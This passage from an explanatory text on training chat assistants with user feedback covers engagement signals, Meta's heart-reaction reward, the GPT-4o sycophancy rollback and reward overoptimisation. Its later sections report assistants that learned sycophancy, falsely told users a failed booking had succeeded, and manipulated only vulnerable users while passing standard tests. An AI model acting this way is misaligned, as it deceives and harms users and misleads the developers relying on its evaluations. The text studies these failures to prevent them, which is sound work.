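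These are mathematical results about idealised users, and the calculation requires the observer to know β. It also requires evidence about other genres, such as documentaries, which a service will stop collecting if it offers only thrillers once it has found that they are the user's favourite.

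## Taking rewards from ordinary use

A film service can compute a reward without asking its users anything, by recording which films they start, how long they watch and whether they come back the next week. This implicit feedback costs little to collect and comes from the people who use the system, whereas comparisons usually come from paid workers. But people click, watch and type for their own reasons, so the designer still has to work out what each action shows about whether they got what they wanted.

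### What deployed systems record

Three studies indicate roughly how often the common signals arrive. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counted heart reactions to Meta's chat assistant. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) recorded how people used X, formerly Twitter. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorted the messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations from people who shared their logs in return for free access to ChatGPT's models.

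| Signal | What it measures | How often it arrives | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs and heart reactions | Whether a response pleased or annoyed someone enough to press a button | A heart for about 1 message in 1,000 (Meta) | People with mild opinions |
| Clicks, likes, reposts, replies | Interest, approval or an urge to argue | About 3 interactions per 100 views (X) | People who only read |
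| Time spent | Attention | Constantly, from everyone | People who found what they needed and left, whose short visits look like failures |
| Return visits | Usefulness, habit or lack of an alternative | Once per user, after days or weeks | People who left, whose reasons stay unknown |
| Rewordings and corrections | What was wrong with the last response | 27% of messages (WildChat) | People who gave up after one response |
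| Repeated requests | Dissatisfaction, with no reason given | 5% of messages (WildChat) | The same people |
| Survey answers | What users want when they stop to think | Rarely | People who skip surveys |

A small share of users can dominate these signals. Epstein and colleagues observed 1,023 people, but all 961 interactions they could analyse came from 149 of them. A feed trained only on likes, reposts and replies would have learned nothing directly from the other 85%.

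Estimates of how often follow-up messages contain feedback vary widely, even for the same conversations. *WildReward* found feedback in about 18% of WildChat follow-ups, almost all of it negative. Jin and colleagues' categories imply about 45%. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found it in the second message of 30 out of 34 hand-labelled WildChat conversations. That study counted any rewording or request for missing detail as feedback, and its conversations were longer than average. The labelling model in *WildReward* chose "neutral" whenever it lacked strong evidence. A designer who reports "user feedback" therefore needs to define the term.

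Praise is rare in all three studies. To get more positive examples, *WildReward* counts an engaged follow-up question as a sign of mild satisfaction. This is often reasonable, but someone may also ask a follow-up because the first explanation was confusing.

### Clicks and considered choices

Social media feeds mostly rank posts by how likely a user is to interact with them. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten types of interaction, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. Using these predictions as a reward assumes that people interact with what they want to see, but someone may spend two minutes on an infuriating post and then wish they had never seen it.

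*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested how much engagement differs from what users say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension covered each person's page while it collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

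| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's ranking, compared with the latest tweets (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Users want tweets like these | +0.06 |
| Users want political tweets like these | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. But users only slightly preferred the tweets it chose overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in a plain list of recent tweets. Both lists depended on whom people followed, so that alone can't explain the difference.

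Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and less partisan content than Twitter's feed. Most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People who choose their feed deliberately may therefore choose to hear less from their opponents. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm, so a platform with thousands of candidates might get a different result. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell greatly and people did not see more from their own side.

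Survey answers aren't a perfect record of what people want either. Someone may tell a researcher that they want serious news and still enjoy gossip after work. But survey answers are a useful second measurement because they have different faults from clicks. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many platforms already use predicted survey answers in ranking, and that doing so can help keep users. Engagement still dominates ranking, partly because survey answers are scarce.

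Some forms of engagement match people's values much better than others. Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American users of X in late 2024 to state their values, then used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, compared with −0.15 for posts that X's algorithm promoted.

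| Action | Correlation with own values, Democrats | Correlation with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Replies made up 6.8% of interactions, but X's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a reply counts 27 and every other interaction counts 1. In 1,000 interactions, the 68 replies would add up to 1,836 points and the other 932 interactions to 932, so replies would provide about two thirds of the reward. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm then shows them more posts like those. Their data fit this explanation but don't prove it, since nobody changed the weight on replies. Lowering that weight looks like an easy experiment for a designer to run.

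### A heart button as a reward

Chat assistants have reaction buttons too. Han and colleagues, at Meta, wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction. They compared new users' reactions on the first day with whether those users were still active in the second week. Users whose share of responses with hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. For the same difference in thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs down they were 7% lower. These are correlations, and people who already like an assistant may press more hearts.

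The team fitted a reward model to one million responses, with up to ten turns of conversation before each. It predicts the probability that a response will get a heart. Hearts were so rare that the team raised their share of the training data from about 0.1% to 10%, which multiplies the odds of a heart by

(0.1 / 0.9) / (0.001 / 0.999) ≈ 111.

The predicted probabilities are therefore far too high for real use, but the same correction applies to every response, so their order doesn't change. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tried each version on users.

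Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama model, weighting helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three but varying the weight on hearts. They compared the versions in an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random, with at least a million prompts per version.

| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
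| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is only 280 more hearts per million messages, on top of about 1,000. The smaller increase was 97 hearts, with a confidence interval from 7 to 187. That interval assumes that prompts are independent, but one person may send many, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. This makes the smaller gain rather doubtful, though the larger one is much harder to dismiss.

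The reward model had learned to associate farewells with hearts. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The heart was for the whole conversation, but the reward model credited the last message. The trained assistants learned to end conversations and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one conversation, a user kept typing gibberish, and the assistant trained with the highest weight said goodbye every time.

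Hearts also over-represent certain kinds of use. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling factual from non-factual responses, and it gave justified refusals low scores because people seldom give a heart after being refused. Filtering the training data hardly helped with refusals, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to offset the low scores.

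### How a follow-up message becomes a training signal

A heart shows only that someone was pleased. A follow-up message can show what to change. Suppose a user asks for a packing list for a weekend in Oslo, gets sixty items, and replies, "Too long. Just what fits in hand luggage." Jin and colleagues turn such a reply into training data in five steps:

1. A language model sorts the user's messages into first requests, new requests, repeated requests, praise, and second attempts with feedback. The complaint about the list belongs to the last group.
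2. The assistant receives the original request, its own long list and the complaint, and writes a shorter list.
3. A reward model scores both lists. If the new one scores lower, the developers throw the pair away. A second filter removes other pairs of poor quality.
4. A language model summarises the user's earlier conversations in a short description, such as "prefers brief, practical answers".
5. DPO trains the assistant to prefer the short list to the long one, given the original request and the description of the user. The complaint itself no longer appears, so the assistant has to learn to write the short list first time.

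Most requests get no such reply. For these, the assistant writes 64 responses, and a reward model with access to the description of the user picks the best and worst as a pair.

*WildReward* instead converts the reply into a grade from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction), leaving out neutral replies. Its reward model learns to estimate the probabilities that a response will get a grade above 1, above 2 and above 3. The reward is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 for the long packing list, its reward is 2.6. This method uses the order of the grades without assuming equal steps between them. The scores are also meant to be comparable across prompts, unlike those of a Bradley–Terry model, which can add a different constant for every prompt. Training a Llama model with this reward raised its average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with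 60.4 when using a conventional reward model.

The fifth step matters because an assistant can become good at using complaints without becoming better at avoiding them. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that ordinary training on two-turn exchanges improved the second response but hardly changed the first. Their critiques came from a judge model, not from users, but the difficulty is the same. They instead train the first response to resemble the revised one, with this training signal:

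reward of the revised response − average reward of the first responses.

Suppose half of the first responses and all of the revisions are correct. GRPO would subtract the revisions' average reward from each revision's reward, which gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the assistant learns nothing. Subtracting the first responses' average instead gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the assistant keeps learning until its first responses are correct.

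To test their method, Jin and colleagues had a language model play each user and choose between a new response and ChatGPT's original one.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Preferred to ChatGPT's response |
|---|---|
| No further training | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites made with the user's feedback | 52.0% |
| The same, with a description of the user in the prompt | 54.9% |
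| Reward model without a description of the user | 47.9% |
| Reward model with a description of the user | 51.3% |

Ten people who compared responses also preferred both trained versions to the original Llama model, 73% and 74% of the time. But most of the improvement, 13.8 of the 19.5 points for rewrites, came without any feedback from users. The feedback may be able to help more than the remaining 5.7 points, because the researchers had replaced ChatGPT's responses in the training data with Llama's. For example, a user's complaint that ChatGPT's sixty-item list was "too long" could end up attached to a twelve-item list from Llama.

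Training on rewrites improved the results by 23.4 points with the filter in the third step, but by only 2.5 points without it. This could mean that raw user feedback is mostly noise, or that the assistant learned largely from the reward model in the filter.

### Is the feedback noisy, or the judge?

Liu and colleagues found that training on user feedback improved responses to the short questions in one benchmark but not to the longer, more complex ones in another. They also had a strong model answer users' requests twice, once from scratch and once with the user's complaint. A reward model rated the second answer higher only 19% of the time when its input left out the complaint, and 48% of the time when the complaint was included.

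Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the judge is often at fault. They planted errors in 2,000 responses to difficult requests, such as an instruction to import the wrong software library. Two models then revised the responses with and without simulated feedback.

| | Errors fixed without feedback | Errors fixed with feedback |
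|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |

The researchers then picked out the cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the error. A strong AI judge preferred the correct revision in 80.9% of these cases for the smaller model, but in only 54.6% for the larger one. Errors that a good model can't find for itself seem to be hard for a judge to notice too. In real conversations the judge did even worse, at 54% for the smaller model and 34% for the larger one. However, human labellers agreed only weakly with the automatic check of which real problems had been fixed, so the results from planted errors are better evidence.

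If this is right, a filter that scores rewrites without the user's complaint may remove the most valuable corrections, those the model could not have made alone. Showing the judge the complaint would help it recognise these corrections, but would also make it more likely to approve whatever the user asked for, including changes that are wrong.

Some complaints should not change the assistant's behaviour for everyone. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study, an AI classifier labelled only 47.9% of the feedback in real conversations as applicable to all future users. A request to make a pasta recipe vegan, for instance, doesn't show what the next person wants. Feedback can also reward the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues found users who praised assistants for going along with harmful requests.

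Complaints about refusals need particular care. *WildReward* corrected 572 of its about 186,000 labels, all in cases where a user had complained about a justified refusal. This raised its accuracy on prompts that call for a refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. It also lowered accuracy on harmless prompts that resemble these from 97.0% to 72.0%, so the reward model favoured refusals more in general. The correction was probably worth making, but a developer who measured only the first accuracy would miss the drop in the second.

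### Polite users and hidden failures

A further problem for an assistant that learns continually is that each day's mistakes affect the next day's behaviour. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied this with small language models that attempted 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts a judge had accepted. In most experiments, the model was given a request and had to buy matching products in a simulated online shop. All the users were simulated.

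The first experiment compared ways of judging the attempts. The model started with a score of about 13 out of 100.

| Who decides what the model learns from | Average score after 14 days |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | 27 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14 |

When the model rated its own work, it improved for about a week and then got worse. Five models that received input from the user but rated their own work continued for a year and ended with an average score of 5, while one trained on true outcomes still scored 61.

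Kongsilp then built a separate, fixed model that only scored users' reactions. An early version scored politeness as approval. One simulated user, whose assistant had bought nothing, thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the model gave this reaction the top score. Three of the five assistants trained this way learned from such farewells on their first night and soon bought almost nothing. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and ignored the reaction if not. It scored 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as successes, down from 15.8%. After two weeks, four of the five assistants trained with this version scored between 53 and 60.

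By day 60 these four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons came from failed attempts. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, because clear approval was rare. Kongsilp does not know why they declined. Having so few lessons is one possible cause, but some assistants in an earlier experiment had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

Users can also be sincerely wrong. In a customer-service simulation, customers couldn't see whether the assistant had really changed their booking. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks completed by the larger of the two models fell from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered the share, to 13%, so false thanks explain at most part of the fall. With only three runs of each kind, the difference between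 4% and 13% is uncertain.

These models are very small, and the shopping task mainly taught them to complete a purchase. Larger assistants might judge themselves more accurately and be harder to ruin with a few bad lessons. But no model, whatever its size, can infer an outcome from a user's reactions if the user didn't know about it.

Programmers are better placed, because they usually find out whether code works. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Tencent trained a code-completion system on the code programmers finally kept. When the system suggests code, the software records the text before and after the gap. Once the programmer moves on, it extracts whatever now fills the gap, and a language model trims this to a piece that someone could check in a few seconds. The completion system then learns to suggest that piece. The share of suggestions that programmers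 accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

Final edits contain more information than a thumbs down, and the programmer has a reason to get them right. But the acceptance rate is itself a signal from ordinary use. Short suggestions are easy to accept, so the trimming may account for some of the increase. Measuring how much accepted code remains a month later would be more convincing.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

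The best-known failure involving rewards from ordinary use was a ChatGPT update that led to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The main source is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, a week after the update.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each, it tested many small changes separately, then combined them in one model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals scored each response, and their relative weights shaped the resulting model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

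Before the launch, the company's standard tests looked good. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its launch process did not test for it. The company gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' doubts and launched the model.

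The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

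OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". An extra reward can do this even if the primary one is unchanged. Suppose an honest response scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.2 on users' ratings, and a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight above 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43, the flattering response has the higher total, even though the primary reward still scores the honest one higher.

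Training on thumbs-up ratings is a plausible cause of ChatGPT's sycophancy, especially given how training on heart reactions affected Meta's assistant. People often cite the episode as proof, but OpenAI's account doesn't show that the thumbs reward was the main cause or that it would have caused trouble alone. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and says that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also mentions cases in which memory made sycophancy worse. It doesn't estimate how much each change contributed, or report results from a model trained with everything except the new reward, which would isolate that reward's effect.

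The account is much stronger evidence about testing, because the company admitted, against its own interest, that a sycophantic model had passed its automatic tests and its A/B test with users. The A/B test could not have independently checked the new reward, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users give flattery a thumbs up, a more flattering model will do well on both the reward and the test.

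OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, offer some users an optional early trial, improve its A/B tests, and write clearer announcements that include known limitations.

### Before training on user feedback

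A developer who wants to use these signals can prepare in four ways:

- Filter the feedback. Remove thanks from users who couldn't see the result, complaints about justified refusals, and personal requests that shouldn't apply to everyone. Read some of what the filter removed as well as what it kept, since it may be discarding good corrections.
- Weight the feedback against other signals, and train versions with several different weights. Han and colleagues found the farewells this way. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when a response already has a high helpfulness score, which would leave "bye" available for users who are in fact leaving.
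- Hold out a slower measure of satisfaction, such as a survey a week later that asks whether the advice worked. Keep it out of the training reward, or it will stop being an independent check. Work out in advance how many users it needs, because even a million prompts per version gave only a rough estimate of a 10% change in hearts.
- Decide what blocks a launch before anyone sees the A/B results. For a chat assistant, this could be a maximum rate of agreeing with false statements, together with a named group of testers who can stop the release without having to prove their case in numbers.

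## What hard optimisation does to a reward based on approval

People mostly approve of accurate answers and working code, so a reward fitted to their approval will rank most responses correctly. But training makes high-scoring responses more common, including those the reward overrates, so its few mistakes matter more the harder a developer trains on it.

### How training reweights responses

Developers usually train a chat assistant to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best policy for this objective is

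π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Here π_base(y | x) is the original probability of response y to prompt x, r is the reward and β is the strength of optimisation. Z(x) is the sum of π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) over all responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. In the constrained methods for language models, β has the reverse role, so a higher value means weaker optimisation.

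Suppose a user believes that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. The original model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user the other 70%. The reward is 1.0 for agreement and 0.5 for correction. At strength β = 2, agreement has a weight of 0.3 × e² ≈ 2.22 and correction has a weight of 0.7 × e¹ ≈ 1.90, so the trained model agrees 2.22 / 4.12 ≈ 54% of the time. It agrees 41% of the time at β = 1 and 76% at β = 4.

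This reward may still look good in testing. Suppose 80% of users' claims are true and the original model agrees with 90% of the true ones. The reward then scores the right response higher for 80% of claims.

| Strength β | Agrees with true claims | Agrees with false claims | Right response overall | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 30% | 86.0% | 0.89 |
| 1 | 94% | 41% | 86.7% | 0.92 |
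| 2 | 96% | 54% | 86.1% | 0.94 |
| 4 | 99% | 76% | 83.6% | 0.97 |

Light training improves accuracy slightly, because the model had been correcting some users who were right. Harder training moves accuracy towards 80%, the score of a model that agrees with everything. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would choose the least accurate model in the table.

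### How a bias in raters' choices becomes behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model agree more with false claims. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the false claim and 0 if it corrects it. The change in the rate of agreement is

Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z,

where the covariance is over the original model's responses. Agreement therefore rises exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average value of e^(βr) than correcting ones. If p is the original rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are these two averages, the change equals

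p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

In the muscle example at β = 4, agreement rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × (54.6 − 7.4) / 21.6 ≈ 0.46, from 30% to 76%.

The factor p(1 − p) is small for a model that almost never agrees with the false claim, so Shapira and colleagues conclude that a confident model hardly changes. But harder training can still change it substantially. With the same rewards, a model that starts at 1% agreement reaches 7% at a training strength of 4 and 60% at a strength of 10.

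The difference in reward comes from raters' comparisons of the responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters need to choose the agreeing response only 62% of the time to produce a difference of 0.5, because the log-odds of that choice are ln(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.5. Training on this modest preference makes the model agree 76% of the time at a strength of 4 and 96% at 8.

When responses vary in quality, Shapira and colleagues average these log-odds over all pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. They prove that this average equals the difference in average reward between the two kinds of response if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and comparisons are unlimited. When training is very weak, the sign of this difference determines whether agreement rises or falls.

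With stronger training, the average reward can be misleading. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where following it would be dangerous. The average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09, so the average reward favours correction. But agreement rises from 30% to 37% at a strength of 1 and to 66% at a strength of 4, because the model stops giving the dangerous responses and gives more of the pleasant ones, which are still wrong.

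Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. A shared mistake is most likely when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as with a thumbs-up button. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that separate raters would produce a less sycophantic reward, but did not test this. Earlier research at Anthropic, which Fortune (2026) quotes, also concluded that human preferences probably account for part of assistants' sycophancy.

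### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement above accuracy, using factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the assistant's. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, then scored them all. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The three reward models ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones did no better.

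They then sampled N responses from a different model and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. As N increased, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. Harder optimisation therefore made the model more truthful on most prompts. However, after reinforcement learning, the same model was more sycophantic over the full set than it had been before.

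The figure of 30–40% is a rough estimate. The instructions to agree may also have made responses warmer or more confident, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or emotional tone. Some of the prompts are also poor tests of sycophancy. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, so agreeing is hardly a factual error. The best-of-N results are more convincing because they confirm a prediction about the direction of change on two groups of prompts.

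### A penalty for agreeing with false claims

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever the assistant agrees with a false claim:

λ = (1/β) ln(m₁ / m₀), or 0 if this is negative.

In the muscle example, the penalty λ is 0.5 at any optimisation strength. Both responses then have a reward of 0.5, and agreement stays at 30%. In the example with dangerous responses, the penalty has to rise from 0.30 at a strength of 1 to 0.38 at a strength of 4, so a developer who trains harder must recalculate it. Of all policies that agree with false claims no more often than the original model, the policy trained with this penalty is provably the closest to the one the developer would otherwise have trained.

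The method prevents an increase but leaves the original 30% in place. It also needs a detector that can recognise false claims and tell agreement from neutrality, which is difficult when a response supports a claim through selective framing. An assistant could learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. For practical use, they suggest one λ for all false claims, because calculating one for each prompt would take too much computation.

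Their analysis assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any preference, and training that finds the exact best policy. In practice, a reward model has to extrapolate when it scores responses unlike those it was trained on, and a developer who optimises hard against it will find some of its worst errors.

### When the reward model itself is wrong

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect of such errors. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores, the gold reward, as the truth. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. When they optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

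They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π / π_base) over the new policy's responses. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold reward was approximately

- d(a − b d) for best-of-N, and
- d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the proxy model and its training data. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a / 2b and disappears at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000.

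Random errors alone would not usually cause a decline. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in proxy reward is real, however hard the developer optimises. Gao and colleagues infer from the decline that either the noise has a different distribution or something besides noise is involved. A reward that systematically favours agreement with false claims, as in the first table, can produce the same rise and fall.

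Larger proxy models and more comparisons both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Adding a KL penalty to the reward worked only as early stopping. It did not give a better gold reward at the same distance from the original model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same problem in methods that, like DPO, fit no separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Correcting for response length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

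Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the true gain is at most

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)),

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling and risks exploiting errors in the proxy. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful limit on K by only about 2.3. If p is 0.5, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by 41%.

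The theory assumes that each response's quality is independent of the others, so comparing two responses gives no information about similar ones. Real reward models do generalise, but the predicted pattern still explained 97–99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled the comparisons, and the proxies had between 0.6 billion and 4 billion.

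In these experiments, the gold model's judgement is correct by definition. More comparisons can therefore fix a proxy that mispredicts its raters' choices, but not a bias in the choices themselves. A reward model trained on unlimited thumbs-up data would predict thumbs up perfectly, including those people give to flattery.

### How people rate an assistant that sides with them

The best evidence that people approve of sycophancy comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) in the *Science* paper *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 assistants endorsed what users had done or planned to do, and found that the assistants did so 49% more often than people did, on average. In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the community had judged every poster in the wrong, but the assistants sided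 with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

These rates leave out responses that took no clear side. For the harmful statements, the typical model took a side in only about 1,400 of 6,560 cases, so it endorsed roughly one statement in ten overall. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which their developers have since replaced, so current assistants may behave differently.

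Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a response that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people talked to an assistant for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives.

| Effect of a sycophantic response, compared with a critical one | Imagined conflicts | Real conflict |
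|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% and −21% | −10% |

People rated the sycophantic responses 9–15% higher for quality. In the two experiments that used only AI advisers, they also reported 6–9% more trust and were 13% more willing to return with similar questions. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received sycophantic responses apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Telling people the advice came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not significantly reduce its influence.

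These effects matter for training because developers use quality ratings and return visits as rewards. The effects are also hard to catch with a later survey, because someone whose assistant persuaded them not to apologise may still think a week later that the advice was good.

The experiments don't show how much a reward model would favour sycophancy. Each participant saw only one kind of response, so there were no direct comparisons from which to calculate the log-odds. The experiments also left out a neutral response, because readers often took neutral ones as approval. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from people disliking criticism. A reward would favour endorsement over criticism in either case, but a developer who knew that dislike of criticism was a cause could try criticism that is easier to accept.

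### Assistants that learn whom to manipulate

Bad advice may win approval from only some users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an assistant can recognise these users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users, whose ratings came from another language model. In each round, they used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

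When every user was vulnerable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The assistant encouraged people to use drugs and agreed with extreme political views. In a booking task, the reservation system always failed, but users couldn't see the error message. The assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues then simulated therapy conversations in which only 2% of users were vulnerable. The assistant could see notes about each user's background and character. It learned to validate vulnerable users' harmful behaviour while giving the others sensible advice. In one test, a restaurant owner called Mateo asked for help with his anger towards his staff and wife. When the notes described him as open to feedback, the assistant suggested exploring the causes of his anger. When they described him as believing everything the assistant told him, it advised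 him to yell more and said his wife should be more submissive.

A small calculation shows why 2% can be enough. Suppose users rate responses out of ten as follows:

| What the assistant does | Vulnerable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 5 | 7 | 6.96 |
| Validates everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Validates only vulnerable users | 9 | 7 | 7.04 |

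Sound advice earns a much higher average reward than manipulation if the assistant can't tell users apart. If it can, manipulating only the 2% gives the highest average. In the reweighting formula, the notes are part of the prompt x, so training adjusts responses separately for each kind of user.

The notes in the main experiment nearly identified the vulnerable users. In follow-up experiments, Williams and colleagues made half the users vulnerable and replaced this clue with an arbitrary one, such as a preference for red over blue. The assistant learned to use that too. It made more mistakes when the only clues were subtle differences in what users wrote, or differences that appeared later in the conversation. About 75% of conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, compared with 20% of conversations with other users.

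Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. Williams and colleagues ran two tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language, on which lower scores are better.

| Assistant | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% of users vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
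| Therapy, all users vulnerable, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Mixing in safety data did little to reduce harmful behaviour with users, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training examples. The last assistant still behaved harmfully but had the best test scores, so a developer who relied on these tests would have thought the problem was solved.

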